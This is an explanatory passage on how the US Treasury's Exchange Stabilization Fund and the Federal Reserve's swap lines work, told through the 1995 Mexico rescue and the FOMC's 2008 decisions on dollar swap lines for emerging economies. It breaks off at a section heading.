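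On paper, these limits did not completely rule out an American loan to Thailand in the summer of 1997. But any sizeable loan would have meant defending another foreign bailout to a hostile Congress, and that may have been the greater obstacle. The limits lapsed on 30 September 1997, leaving the six-month rule and the reporting requirements. Seven bills to restrict ESF loans never reached the floor in that Congress, and the House voted down an amendment to bring back restrictions in July 1998.

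Congress has been stricter about domestic uses of the fund. In September 2008 the Treasury pledged it to guarantee American money market funds, arguing that this would protect the dollar. The Treasury paid out nothing and collected $1.2 billion in fees, but Congress banned similar guarantees in the future, apart from a temporary exception in 2020. It has not passed a comparable ban on foreign loans.

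### Why the Federal Reserve can create dollars

The Federal Reserve relies on a different law, section 14 of the Federal Reserve Act of 1913, which lets its regional banks trade foreign currency with foreign banks and hold accounts for foreign central banks. The section doesn't mention swap lines, which the Federal Reserve first set up in 1962 to protect the dollar's link to gold.

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets American interest rates, also controls the swap lines. *Central Bank Liquidity Swaps*, a primer on the economics website Money, Banking and Financial Markets, explains that this is because swaps change the size of the Federal Reserve's balance sheet, for which the committee is responsible. The committee renews the swap authorisations every year and keeps permanent lines with the central banks of Canada, Britain, Japan, Switzerland and the euro area. The Treasury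 Secretary has no vote on the committee, but the President appoints seven of its twelve voting members with the Senate's consent, so a President with enough vacancies to fill could change its policy.

The Federal Reserve can create dollars by adding to the balances of the accounts that banks hold with it, because those balances are its own debts to the banks. The Treasury also has an account there, but it can spend only what it has collected in taxes, borrowed or raised by selling assets. The Federal Reserve can therefore lend far more. At the end of 2008, foreign central banks owed it $554 billion under swap lines, about 25 times what the Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund (ESF) held in Treasury securities in 2025.

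The New York Fed also trades on the Treasury's behalf, so the two powers can be confused. Its traders carried out the yen purchase of July 2026, but they acted "purely as fiscal agent" and used Treasury money, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026).

In 1995 the Federal Reserve agreed to provide up to $6 billion of the package for Mexico in short-term swaps, and the Treasury promised to make sure the Fed was repaid. Alfred Broaddus, president of the Richmond Fed, accepted that this was formally legal. But *The FIMA Cap and the Fed's Balance Sheet* (Money, Banking and Financial Markets, 2026) quotes him telling his colleagues that the whole package was "in substance a fiscal action" and "a raid on our independence". He thought elected politicians should decide whether to lend public money to a foreign government, and that the Fed was helping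 them avoid the decision.

### One swap from start to finish

On 18 March 2020, early in the pandemic, the European Central Bank (ECB) drew $36.3 billion from its swap line for seven days at 0.45 percent, according to Brookings' *What are Federal Reserve swap lines?*. Money markets usually count a year as 360 days, so the interest was

$36.3 billion × 0.0045 × 7/360 ≈ $3.2 million

Suppose a euro is worth $1.10. The Federal Reserve adds $36.3 billion to the ECB's account in New York, and the ECB adds €33 billion to the Federal Reserve's account in Europe. The ECB then lends the dollars to commercial banks, which pledge bonds or other assets as collateral. A week later, the banks repay the ECB, the ECB repays the Federal Reserve with interest, and the Federal Reserve returns the euros. The two central banks reverse the exchange at the original rate, so neither loses money if the exchange rate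 changes.

| Stage | Federal Reserve holds | ECB holds | Commercial banks hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the exchange | €33 billion | $36.3 billion | No dollars yet |
| After the ECB lends | €33 billion | Loans of $36.3 billion, backed by collateral | $36.3 billion |
| A week later | $3.2 million of interest | Its own euros again | Their collateral again |

Suppose a bank borrows $1 billion from the ECB and fails, and its collateral sells for only $900 million. The ECB loses $100 million but still owes the Federal Reserve the full amount. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Central Bank Currency Swaps Tracker* describes the receiving central bank as lending the money on "at its own risk". This division of labour is sensible because the ECB knows European banks much better than the Federal Reserve does.

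The Federal Reserve could lose money only if the ECB failed to pay, and the Fed would then still hold €33 billion, which it could sell for close to what it was owed. A weaker currency gives much less protection. The peso lost nearly half its value against the dollar in the year after December 1994, so a lender holding pesos would have seen its security shrink just when Mexico was most likely to default. For its longer swaps with Mexico, the Treasury therefore required Mexico to adjust the pesos every quarter to maintain their dollar value. Even so, pesos are poor security against a Mexican collapse, which is why the oil revenue mattered.

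### Borrowing against Treasuries

Many central banks without a swap line own US Treasury securities. In March 2020 some of them sold Treasuries to raise cash, which added to the strain on the market for US government debt. Brookings puts total foreign sales that month at about $150 billion. The Federal Reserve responded with the FIMA (foreign and international monetary authorities) repo facility, which it made permanent in July 2021. A foreign central bank can use it to borrow dollars against Treasuries it keeps at the New York Fed, and gets the securities back when it repays.

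The Federal Reserve takes less risk this way than in a swap, because its security is American government debt instead of a foreign currency. It also limits each borrower to $60 billion. An FOMC subcommittee of three officials (the Federal Reserve's chair and vice chair and the president of the New York Fed) can change that limit, but the full committee can take the power back. In August 2026 the Treasury Secretary publicly asked for a higher limit after joining Japan in buying yen.

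For the borrower, the main difference between the FIMA facility and a swap line is that FIMA requires it to own Treasuries already. With a swap line, the ECB can get dollars in exchange for euros that it creates itself. FIMA only lets a country turn existing reserves into cash without selling them, so it is useful to Japan, which has about $1 trillion of reserves, but of little use to a country that has spent nearly all of its reserves, as Mexico had by January 1995.

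## How was Mexico rescued in 1995?

By mid-December 1994, Mexico's government owed almost three times as much in short-term, dollar-linked debt as its central bank held in reserves. After the murder of the presidential candidate Luis Donaldo Colosio in March, investors became wary of bonds that paid a fixed sum in pesos. The government sold them *tesobonos* instead, short-term bonds whose repayment in pesos rose with the dollar. Tesobonos carried a much lower interest rate, but a devaluation would make them far more expensive to repay. *Restructuring and Forgiveness in Financial Crises A*, by McNamara, Rhee and Metrick, reports that the value of outstanding tesobonos rose more than ninefold between the end of March and December, to $29.2 billion.

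The rescue took about two months to arrange. For the first two and a half weeks, Mexico tried to manage without an IMF loan.

### Mexico turned to Washington first

On 19 December, Zapatista rebels briefly took over several towns in the southern state of Chiapas, and investors began selling Mexican shares and bonds. The finance minister, Jaime Serra, called in business and labour leaders that evening, because the government had promised to consult them before changing the exchange-rate system. Serra proposed letting the peso float, but they would accept only a 15 percent devaluation. According to the IMF's official history, the people who heard the news that evening were probably the first to move their money abroad. The central bank spent half of its remaining reserves in two days defending the new rate. On 22 December the government let the peso float, and the price of a dollar rose to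 4.8 pesos, from 3.46 on the 19th.

Mexican officials had kept the US Treasury informed of their plans but told the IMF nothing. Stanley Fischer, the IMF's second-in-command, learned of the devaluation at 11 p.m. the night before, when a Treasury official mentioned it during a phone call about the Middle East. But GAO found a memorandum from the same day in which Treasury staff worried that Mexico might act before Christmas without consulting them.

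Mexico then asked the United States and Canada to activate their swap lines, which normally required a statement from the IMF that Mexico's policies were sound. The IMF's Managing Director, Michel Camdessus, refused to give one unless Mexico at least asked for a visit from IMF staff. Mexico agreed reluctantly, and the IMF issued the statement.

On 26 December, Serra and the central bank governor, Miguel Mancera, spent the day at the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, and reached the IMF at about 9:30 in the evening. Serra hoped to raise about $40 billion from the United States, Canada, other central banks and commercial banks. He wanted the IMF only to endorse his policies. Fischer doubted that anyone would lend so much unless the IMF lent too, but he could not persuade Serra and Mancera to ask for a stand-by arrangement. Mexico had joined the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, in May,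 and borrowing from the IMF would have been an embarrassing setback. Mexico did accept a small IMF mission, as long as it stayed secret and did not negotiate a programme.

The US Treasury encouraged Mexico to think it could avoid the IMF. Lawrence Summers, who ran the Treasury's international policy, believed that Mexico had a temporary cash shortage that the United States could cover through the swap lines. He made a public statement of support on 29 December. The next day, according to *The Fed's "Tequila Crisis"* (Sablik, 2017), the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee held an emergency conference call on Mexico. At the start of January, Mexico announced a support fund of about $18 billion, half of it from an enlarged American swap line. The IMF had not yet lent anything when The Independent reported that month that Mexico had drawn on the fund for the first time and that the Federal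 Reserve had bought pesos.

The peso kept falling, though. Guillermo Ortiz, who replaced Serra as finance minister on 29 December, had sat on the IMF's Executive Board in the 1980s and was more open to borrowing from it. On 5 January he explained the government's plans to several hundred bankers and investors in New York, and the peso rose. Flying home the next morning, he heard that the peso was falling again and ordered the pilot to take him to Washington. He had lunch with Camdessus, and they announced that Mexico was seeking an IMF loan.

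### The plan that Congress would not pass

Ortiz's staff had calculated that $40 billion to $50 billion of foreign debt was coming due soon, while the central bank's net reserves were close to zero. That weekend, Fischer and Summers decided that $25 billion should be enough. It would cover about half of the debt and, they hoped, persuade private creditors to roll over the rest. They thought the IMF could lend only about $2.5 billion in 1995, so most of the money would have to come from elsewhere.

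Robert Rubin became Treasury Secretary on 10 January and spent his first hour in office asking President Clinton to support a rescue. According to Rubin's memoir, written with Weisberg, he and Summers argued mainly from American interests. They estimated that a Mexican default could increase illegal immigration by 30 percent and that, in the worst case, a wider crisis could cut American growth by half to one percentage point a year. When Summers mentioned $25 billion, one of Clinton's advisers thought he meant $25 million. The president's chief of staff supported the plan but warned that a failed rescue could cost Clinton the 1996 election.

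Two days later, the administration proposed to guarantee $40 billion of new private loans to Mexico. The United States would repay the lenders if Mexico did not, and Mexico would pay a large fee for the guarantee. Alfonse D'Amato, who later attacked the rescue as a misuse of public money, had suggested $40 billion himself, arguing that a bigger sum would discourage speculators. Once the figure was public, any smaller package would look like a retreat. Summers also believed that a rescue should be overwhelmingly large from the start. The American response to Mexico's previous debt crisis, in 1982, was meant only to buy time for talks with creditors. Brookings' *Mexico in Crisis, the U.S. to the Rescue* (1997) calculates that the final 1995 package was about seven times as large, after adjusting for inflation.

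The leaders of both parties in Congress supported the guarantees at first. But on 25 January, members of the House Banking Committee accused Rubin of using taxpayers' money to bail out Wall Street, and support quickly collapsed.

The IMF was meanwhile negotiating its own loan. Camdessus had flown to Mexico City on 11 January in a Mexican presidential jet, without telling even his staff at headquarters. He promised President Ernesto Zedillo an "extraordinary effort" to find more money if Mexico made an extra effort with its finances. IMF negotiators wanted additional budget measures worth 2 percent of the country's output, but Ortiz resisted, and the American guarantee plan strengthened his position. The IMF eventually accepted a looser budget, with a promise to tighten it further if demand grew too fast. On 26 January, Camdessus approved a request for $7.8 billion, three times Mexico's quota,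 and the Executive Board prepared to consider it on 1 February.

### The night of 30 January

On Saturday 28 January, Ortiz told Rubin that Mexico could not make the coming week's payments without immediate American help. Clinton and his advisers began to consider the Exchange Stabilization Fund (ESF), which they could use without a vote in Congress. On Sunday, Summers met the deputies of the other G7 finance ministers in Paris. He told them vaguely that Washington was considering alternatives, and they believed he had promised to consult them before it chose one.

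By Monday, a dollar cost 6.35 pesos. At the IMF, the US director, Karin Lissakers, assured Camdessus that Congress would approve the guarantees. But Fischer had just come back from the World Economic Forum in Davos, where congressmen had told him the plan would almost certainly fail. That evening Newt Gingrich, the Speaker of the House, phoned the White House to say he was withdrawing the proposal because it would lose.

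Clinton's economic advisers spent the evening working on a replacement for the guarantee plan. The president joined them at about 11:00 p.m., and around midnight he agreed to lend Mexico $20 billion from the ESF. This was only half the size of the guarantee plan, but as much as the Treasury could safely spare.

Summers woke Fischer with a phone call at 1:00 a.m. and said the administration would announce the new plan at 9:00. Fischer asked him to wait until they could enlarge it, because traders would attack the peso as soon as they saw how much the official support had shrunk. Summers thought delay was impossible because the New York markets opened at 9:30 and Rubin was due to testify to Congress at 10:00. Around the same time, Edwin Truman of the Federal Reserve phoned the head of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution in Basel that serves central banks, and asked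 him to double a planned $5 billion loan to Mexico.

Fischer later recalled fearing that "Western civilization as we knew it was coming to an end", but he let Camdessus sleep until a few minutes before 6:00.

By the time Camdessus reached his office, shortly before 7:00, he had decided to ask the Board for $17.8 billion instead of $7.8 billion. He also wanted to pay out the original $7.8 billion at once instead of in instalments. The IMF's largest previous commitment was $5.8 billion, to India in 1981. At 7:00 he explained the plan to Rubin, who asked whether he could deliver that much. Camdessus replied that the Board would have to approve it if it wanted to keep him as Managing Director. In return, he asked that the American loan not conflict with the IMF's conditions or with the convention that countries repay the IMF before other lenders.

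At 7:30 Camdessus met his senior staff. He did not want to run down the IMF's cash too far, so he proposed a formula that became known as "$10 billion − X". He would ask countries outside the G10, a group of rich economies already contributing through the BIS, to lend Mexico up to $10 billion, and the IMF would lend whatever remained of that sum. Fischer and Jack Boorman, the IMF's policy chief, preferred to offer $5 billion on condition that the other countries matched it, but Camdessus thought that would take too long. His formula gave those countries little reason to contribute, though, since Mexico could borrow the same total whether they did or not.

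The Executive Board met at 9:00. Some directors, led by Huw Evans of the United Kingdom and Stefan Schoenberg of Germany, reacted bitterly because they thought Camdessus had committed the IMF after talking to the Americans but not to them. Camdessus answered that he had promised only to bring the request to the Board, and asked whether anyone thought he had a real choice. After that, nobody objected to his making a public announcement, provided that the Board formally considered the loan the next day.

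The meeting ended just after 10:00, and Clinton and the IMF both announced the package at 11:15. The Board had not yet voted, and the IMF wrote in its press release headline that Camdessus would "recommend" the increase. But Clinton (1995), in *Statement With Congressional Leaders on Financial Assistance to Mexico*, announced that the IMF had "today agreed" to it.

### The vote

Camdessus scheduled the formal meeting for the afternoon of 1 February so that directors could consult their governments. They did not receive the revised staff report until midday, so he had to postpone the meeting to the evening. While the Board met, the G7 deputies argued over the loan on a long conference call but could not agree. Germany had told Schoenberg to abstain, and Summers feared that a public split in the G7 would alarm investors and undo the benefit of the loan.

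When the meeting ended at 11:30 p.m., seven European members of the Board, who together held about 32 percent of the voting power, seemed to oppose the loan. The directors from Germany, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Norway formally abstained. The French representative expressed strong reservations, but Paris had told him not to object formally. The Belgian representative asked the Board to record an abstention, then withdrew the request on orders from his finance minister.

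The protest could not stop the loan, which needed only a simple majority of the votes cast. During the evening, some people at the meeting wrongly thought that it might need 70 percent of all the voting power, because the IMF also had to amend its budget for lending currencies. Under that rule, the seven chairs could have blocked the loan together, since the rest of the Board held only about 68 percent.

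The Europeans objected both to the loan and to how Camdessus had handled it. On procedure, they complained that they had heard of the increase only that morning, that the Board had skipped its normal three weeks for reading the papers, and that the loan looked like a private deal with Washington. The Germans were also angry with Summers for dropping the guarantee plan without consulting them, which left the IMF to make up the difference. The morning after the vote, Camdessus called those who had abstained to his office and tried to make them withdraw their abstentions, but none did.

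On the substance, they thought the loan was too large, could weaken the IMF's finances, and would create moral hazard. Most of them also doubted that the crisis would spread far. IMF research gave some support to this view, predicting only modest effects on growth in most of Latin America, apart from Argentina. Schoenberg went further and argued that the IMF should not lend to one country to protect another, and that if Argentina was in danger, the IMF should lend to Argentina. Most senior staff disagreed because they thought the IMF had a duty to reduce any threat to the whole financial system.

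The IMF's official history concludes that the protest was mainly about procedure, and notes that the G7 finance ministers unanimously endorsed the loan three days later. Their endorsement is weak evidence, because once the Board had approved the loan, even ministers who disliked it had reason not to alarm investors. European directors had raised their doubts about contagion on 12 January, more than two weeks before the night they objected to. In June, eight of them wrote a joint memorandum asking the IMF not to promise Mexico any specific payments after August. The procedure made them angrier, but many of them had wanted a smaller loan from the start.

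### Why "$50 billion" was really about $40 billion

The IMF and the US government announced a package of about $50 billion. The table shows how they reached that figure and how much of the money Mexico could use.

| Lender | Amount | Could Mexico spend it? |
|---|---|---|
| US Treasury | $20 billion | Yes, in stages |
| IMF | $17.8 billion | Yes, $7.8 billion at once and the rest later |
| BIS | $10 billion | No |
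| Bank of Canada | $1.2 billion | Yes, as a short-term swap |
| World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank | About $1 billion | Yes, once they approved the loans |

GAO's total is $48.8 billion, because it leaves out the development banks and rounds the Canadian loan down to $1 billion. The BIS money was a bigger problem, because Mexico had to pledge liquid assets worth the full $10 billion before it could borrow, and a country with that much to pledge would have had little need for the loan. Without the BIS, the package was worth $40 billion, including $10 billion that Camdessus still hoped to raise partly from other countries.

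The people running the rescue discovered this only gradually. On 2 February, Camdessus began writing to the governors of 32 central banks outside the G10, asking them to lend to Mexico on terms comparable to those of the BIS. He then went to Basel, where several European central bank governors attacked him for overstepping his authority, and he was unwelcome at their monthly meetings for months afterwards. On 16 February the *Financial Times* published a long report on the rescue, and IMF officials realised that the G10 was supplying no usable money. New loans on the same terms would be just as useless, and no other country was likely to offer better terms than the G10. *Message to the Congress on the Financial Crisis in Mexico* (Clinton, 1995) still listed the $10 billion from the BIS as part of the support on 9 March.

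The mistake may have mattered less than its size suggests. Investors did not know at first that the BIS money was unusable, so the $50 billion figure could still reassure them. But relying on that figure was risky because any well-informed journalist could discredit it, and the *Financial Times* did so while the peso was still falling.

### Rubin's threat to cancel

Camdessus and Rubin had different ideas of what the IMF had promised. Rubin thought Mexico needed loans lasting several years, and that the IMF had fully committed to lending $17.8 billion. Camdessus thought Mexico only needed a large sum for a short time, until investors calmed down. He therefore saw short-term loans from other central banks as a good substitute for part of the IMF's money.

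On the morning of 21 February, hours before the United States and Mexico were due to sign their loan agreements, Rubin phoned Camdessus and threatened to cancel unless the IMF went ahead with the full amount. Rubin thought Camdessus had promised to do so, but he increased the pressure by making the dispute public. At the signing ceremony he announced that he expected little or no short-term money from other countries and "fully" expected the IMF to provide its additional $10 billion.

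Camdessus took the dispute to the Board the next day and offered it three choices. The IMF could prepare to lend the whole amount itself, try harder to find other lenders, or withdraw the extra $10 billion and see whether Rubin would really cancel. The last option caused some panic among the directors. After two days, they left the original decision in place, and Camdessus went on looking for lenders, now including ones willing to lend for several years. Although the decision hadn't formally changed, Rubin got what he wanted in practice, because almost everyone understood that the IMF would have to supply nearly all of the $10 billion. That was likely even without his threat, since nobody else had offered to lend.

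### What the United States asked for

The Treasury agreed to lend $3 billion immediately, another $7 billion by the end of June, and the last $10 billion in stages as Mexico needed it. On loans of up to five years, Mexico paid interest that included a charge for the risk of default. The rate was 10.16 percent on the money the Treasury lent in April and May, according to GAO. The IMF charged about 5 percent and did not adjust for the borrower's risk.

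The United States also wanted security, and Mexico offered its oil revenue. Foreign customers of Pemex, the state oil company, paid for their oil through a commercial bank in New York, which had one business day to pass the money to the Bank of Mexico's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. As long as Mexico kept up its payments to the United States, it could withdraw the money freely, several times a day. If Mexico missed a payment, the New York Fed could keep the money in the account and any that came in later. Mexico also had to consult the Treasury if its oil exports fell well below their 1994 level, and the Treasury could demand early repayment if the two sides failed to agree on new terms.

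Treasury officials thought the arrangement would deter a default because it would humiliate any Mexican government to have the United States seize its oil money. They also pointed to five earlier oil agreements with Mexico, none of which the United States had needed to use. GAO noted that the account held little money on any one day, and concluded only that the arrangement made repayment more likely.

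The IMF took no collateral, and one of its officials told GAO that its policy conditions served the same purpose. Some IMF officials were unhappy that the United States would have first claim on a large part of Mexico's income in another crisis, even though the IMF was lending Mexico nearly as much as the United States was. Camdessus had asked Rubin on the morning of 31 January to avoid a similar arrangement. The American agreements did not mention the convention that the IMF gets repaid first.

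### From the low point to the last payment

The signing did not stop money from leaving Mexico. For the next two weeks, Rubin and Summers were convinced the rescue would fail. Summers offered to resign, and Rubin considered backing out of the agreement, but White House officials decided to carry on.

The original programme had assumed that the peso would settle near its level of early January, and by March that was plainly wrong. A rumour also spread that the government would stop people from exchanging pesos for foreign currency. On 9 March, Ortiz announced higher taxes and deeper spending cuts, but no such controls. The next day, a Federal Reserve official told colleagues on a conference call that the peso had fallen to 7.85 to the dollar before the announcement and was now trading at about 6.30. The Treasury paid out its first $3 billion instalment within a few days. By the end of March,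 Mexico had drawn a net $4 billion from the ESF and a net $1 billion from the Federal Reserve, according to the New York Fed (1995).

This timing makes it hard to say how much the 31 January announcement achieved. The IMF's first $7.8 billion, available from 6 February, helped Mexico repay debts it could not roll over, and so probably prevented an immediate default. But the peso recovered only after Mexico tightened its budget five weeks after the announcement. Perhaps neither the money nor the new policies would have been enough alone.

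In June, the Treasury and the IMF had to decide how much more to lend. Neither wanted to take much more of the risk than the other. Summers and Camdessus agreed over lunch that the IMF would pay out about $2 billion in early July and $1.6 billion in August, while the Treasury would lend between $2 billion and $3 billion in July. European directors complained that the IMF was making a firmer commitment than the United States, because the IMF's staff had proposed a full schedule for paying out its remaining money. Other directors refused to make the schedule vaguer, fearing that this would unsettle investors.

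Mexico borrowed its last $1.7 billion from the IMF in December, mainly to show investors that the IMF still supported its policies. By then, it had drawn $12.9 billion from the IMF and $13.5 billion from the United States. With smaller loans from other official lenders, the total for 1995 came to about $28 billion, far below the $50 billion announced in January.

### Who committed the IMF?

According to the IMF's official history, Camdessus thought of the larger loan himself and consulted nobody in the US government beforehand. He never convinced some European officials of this, and they had good reason to doubt it. Clinton introduced the package by saying, "I have worked with other countries to prepare a new package". That afternoon, Rubin told reporters that the IMF had increased its share thanks to Summers's "extraordinary good work" the night before.

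The official history is probably right about who chose the figure. It relies partly on interviews that readers cannot check, and the IMF would prefer people to think its head acted independently. But the story is not very flattering to the IMF, because the Managing Director decides on a record loan before breakfast and stakes his job on the Board's approval. Rubin's memory of being astonished by the offer also supports the history's account. He and Clinton had an obvious motive for taking credit in public, because they had just lost a fight in Congress and needed to show that other lenders were paying their share.

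Yet Washington had a large influence on the decision even if nobody asked Camdessus for more money. It replaced a $40 billion plan with a $20 billion one in the middle of the night and gave the IMF eight hours' notice. Camdessus then had to fill the gap or risk a Mexican default that day. Stone's theory of informal control predicts something similar, in which the other side gives way before the dominant state has to make a threat, although Rubin did make a threat three weeks later.

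Whether the rescue counts as a bypass depends on the stage. In December, Mexico and the Treasury tried to handle the crisis without an IMF loan. But even the swap lines normally required a statement from the IMF, and Camdessus used that requirement to get his staff into Mexico. As the amount grew, the United States depended more on the IMF, both for its money and for its judgment of Mexico's policies. The Treasury's $20 billion covered less than half of what Mexico owed in the near term, and the loan agreements barred further American lending if the Treasury found that Mexico was departing from the policies the IMF had approved.

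The administration avoided Congress more completely than it avoided the IMF, whose directors voted on the IMF's loan while Congress did not vote on the American one. At a U.S. Senate (1995) hearing the day after the signing, one senator said he was still "strongly opposed to the President's unilateral decision".

According to a Carnegie Endowment study of the crisis, the hurried rescue "broke or at least stretched" a number of rules and conventions. For the IMF, "stretched" seems the better word. Its lending limits allowed exceptions, the Board approved the loan by the required majority, and the Europeans could put their protest on record. But the directors had only one real opportunity to stop the larger loan before it became public, the meeting of about an hour on the morning of 31 January, and most of them learned of the plan only when they sat down. By the evening of 1 February, a refusal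 would have meant contradicting what the President of the United States and the IMF itself had announced to the world.

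## How did the Federal Reserve choose who got dollars in 2008 and 2020?

Between December 2007 and October 2008, the Federal Reserve opened swap lines with fourteen foreign central banks and turned down at least seven others. The IMF's Executive Board had no say in these decisions. The Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, the FOMC, made them itself or delegated them to three of its members. The transcript of its meeting on 28 and 29 October 2008 records its debate over the hardest one, whether to lend to emerging economies.

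### Why European banks ran short of dollars

Before the crisis, European banks had bought large amounts of American mortgage securities and other dollar assets. Unlike American banks, they had few dollar deposits to help fund these assets, so they borrowed dollars for short periods or swapped their own currency for them, and had to keep renewing these deals. *The Federal Reserve's Financial Crisis Response C* (Wiggins and Metrick, 2016) cites an estimate that Dutch, German, Swiss and British banks had a dollar funding gap of $1 trillion by mid-2007. That summer, lenders became reluctant to renew.

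European central banks could not create the dollars their banks lacked, and many central banks held fewer dollars in reserve than they later borrowed through the swap lines, according to a New York Fed paper that GAO cites in its 2011 audit of the Federal Reserve's crisis lending. If they had bought dollars in the market, they would have competed with the banks they were trying to help.

The shortage caused trouble in New York too. European banks tried to borrow as soon as the American market opened, which pushed up the overnight interest rate that the Federal Reserve targets. The rate dropped once Europe had closed. On 15 September 2008, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the target was 2 percent, but the rate opened above 3 percent, reached 6 percent by late morning and ended near zero, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *FOMC Transcript 2008 Released*. Foreign banks that could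 not borrow enough also sold mortgages and other assets, adding to the strain on American markets.

The Federal Reserve had a domestic reason to lend abroad, and its chairman, Ben Bernanke, used it to justify the first swap line. The committee approved $20 billion for the European Central Bank (ECB) on 6 December 2007, and $4 billion for the Swiss National Bank within days. The ECB did not want to look like a borrower. *The Federal Reserve's Swap Lines* (Sheets, Truman and Lowery, 2018), an account by three former US officials, describes how the ECB presented itself as helping the Federal Reserve with an American problem. The ECB also passed on to the Federal Reserve all the interest it earned from lending the dollars.

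### From two central banks to ten

The two lines had grown to $55 billion and $12 billion by the time Lehman failed. The next day, 16 September, Bernanke asked the committee for temporary authority to open swap lines as needed. He preferred not to set a limit, he said, "so I know I've got my own bazooka here". The Foreign Currency Subcommittee would hold the authority. Its members were Bernanke, Timothy Geithner of the New York Fed and Donald Kohn, the vice chairman of the Federal Reserve Board. The committee agreed unanimously. According to the minutes, the three could enlarge existing lines and open new ones until 30 January 2009.

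Seven more central banks had swap lines within eight days. The subcommittee could also have approved the next increase alone, but Bernanke took it back to the full committee because it was so large. The Federal Reserve's *Conference Call of the Federal Open Market Committee on September 29, 2008* (2008) records that the call began at 9:00 a.m. Bill Dudley, who ran the New York Fed's market operations, explained that the combined limit would rise from $290 billion to $620 billion and that the announcement would go out at 10:00. Charles Evans of the Chicago Fed asked about the risks to the Fed's balance sheet. Bernanke said there was no credit risk because the borrowers were other central banks. All ten voting members approved the increase.

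The FOMC had less than an hour to consider lending an extra $330 billion, and nobody on the call complained, whereas IMF directors had complained bitterly in 1995 about getting only a day to consider a $17.8 billion loan to Mexico. The FOMC's members were lending to much safer borrowers, and they had delegated the decision two weeks earlier.

In mid-October, the Federal Reserve removed the limits for four central banks, though it kept the right to approve each drawing. The table shows how the lines grew.

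| Announced | Central bank | First limit | Limit at the end of October 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2007 | European Central Bank | $20 billion | None |
| 12 December 2007 | Switzerland | $4 billion | None |
| 18 September 2008 | Japan | $60 billion | None |
| 18 September 2008 | Britain | $40 billion | None |
| 18 September 2008 | Canada | $10 billion | $30 billion |
| 24 September 2008 | Australia, Sweden | $10 billion each | $30 billion each |
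| 24 September 2008 | Denmark, Norway | $5 billion each | $15 billion each |
| 28 October 2008 | New Zealand | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| 29 October 2008 | Brazil, Mexico, South Korea, Singapore | $30 billion each | $30 billion each |

New Zealand's swap line went through without discussion. The committee only had to add the New Zealand dollar to the list of currencies the New York Fed may deal in, and the subcommittee could then open the line.

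### Four requests from emerging economies

The first ten swap lines all went to central banks in rich economies, and the Federal Reserve had been making such arrangements with them for decades. An emerging economy that ran short of dollars usually went to the IMF. In October 2008, during the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank, Mexico's central bank governor, Guillermo Ortiz, asked Federal Reserve officials for a swap line. He had been Mexico's finance minister during the 1995 rescue. Several large Mexican companies had bet against the dollar and were losing heavily as it rose. Ortiz said Mexico would use its own reserves first and that a swap line would reassure investors. The central banks of Brazil, Korea and Singapore also wanted swap lines.

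On 28 October 2008, Nathan Sheets, who ran the Federal Reserve's international division, proposed swap lines of $30 billion each for Mexico, Brazil, Korea and Singapore until the end of April. *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on October 28-29, 2008* (2008), the transcript of the discussion, records his three criteria. The economy had to be large and "systemically important", meaning that its troubles could spread to others. Mexico, Brazil and Korea each had an annual output of around $1 trillion, and Singapore was a major financial centre. A country's policies also had to be sound, so that its difficulties came mostly from abroad, and the swap line had to be likely to help.

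The third test is hard to reconcile with the rest of Sheets's presentation. None of the four countries had immediate plans to draw on a line, and he thought their own reserves would cover most emergencies. Dollar shortages were getting worse in Brazil and Korea but were less acute in Mexico and Singapore. Sheets expected the lines to help mainly by raising confidence, but admitted that this effect was hard to predict. When the Federal Reserve (2008) announced the lines the next day, it described the four as large, systemically important and well managed, and did not mention the third test.

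Gary Stern of the Minneapolis Fed asked what reserves were for if countries didn't use them in a crisis. Geithner replied that a central bank needed to be able to lend dollars quickly without selling American securities during a panic. He also thought that issuing the world's reserve currency "comes with some burdens" and gave the United States an interest in helping, though not an obligation. Kohn worried more specifically that if the four countries had to sell large amounts of their American mortgage agency bonds, American mortgage markets would suffer.

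Jeffrey Lacker and Eric Rosengren, who ran the Richmond and Boston Feds, suggested lending against the four countries' US Treasury securities instead. Rosengren wanted to offer this to other countries too. Those with enough Treasuries at the New York Fed could borrow against them, and the rest would go to the IMF, so the committee would not have to decide whether Chile deserved a swap line. Kohn and Richard Fisher of the Dallas Fed feared that asking the four for collateral would stigmatise them. Bernanke added that the change would mean renegotiating everything, and he hoped to announce the lines the next day.

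The committee settled for other safeguards. The four central banks needed approval for every drawing, and the subcommittee could approve no more than $5 billion at a time. They also had to disclose publicly that they had drawn dollars and how they had lent them out. If one of the central banks failed to repay, the New York Fed could seize other assets that the bank held there. Rosengren pointed out that a country planning to default would withdraw those assets first. Sheets agreed that this was possible, but no drawing would last longer than three months, so the country would have to act fast.

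### Where would it stop?

Much of the discussion was about who would ask next. Thomas Hoenig of the Kansas City Fed warned that after these four the committee would "get three others and not one other". Charles Plosser of the Philadelphia Fed called the plan a slippery slope and imagined a group of refused central banks demanding the same access. Lacker asked how Bernanke should explain to Congress why some countries had qualified and others hadn't.

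Sheets thought India had the next best case, but that its financial system was less developed and less connected to the rest of the world. He acknowledged that any cut-off would be partly arbitrary, and found it helpful that three of the four economies were about the same size. But *Drawing the line*, a political scientist's study of the choice, reports that India's output was also above $1 trillion (Sahasrabuddhe, 2019).

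Bernanke had also consulted Henry Paulson, the Treasury Secretary, and Condoleezza Rice, the Secretary of State. Both agreed that these were "the right four countries" and that the Federal Reserve should probably stop there, for diplomatic as well as economic reasons. Treasury and State Department officials told Sheets's staff that a longer list could bring more requests and political pressure. Plosser did not think the State Department should influence who got a swap line. Judging by the transcript, the two departments seem to have approved a list the Federal Reserve had already drawn up, but nobody said whether they would have accepted a different one.

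Some members made openly diplomatic arguments. Fisher, who had once negotiated trade deals with all four countries, called Mexico a national security risk and Brazil "the dodgiest of the lot". He supported Brazil anyway because it dominated the South American economy. He also mentioned that the United States was trying to conclude a trade agreement with Korea, and he would have considered adding Chile, which he called tiny but important.

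Bernanke then asked each voting member for a view. All ten were in favour, though Plosser and Stern said they were reluctant. Hoenig, Lacker and Rosengren had no vote that year. Several members didn't want the subcommittee to add countries on its own, and Bernanke agreed to bring any further candidate back to the full committee. The minutes record the unanimous decision but not the reluctance, which became public only when the Federal Reserve released the transcript about five years later.

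### The IMF as the place to send everyone else

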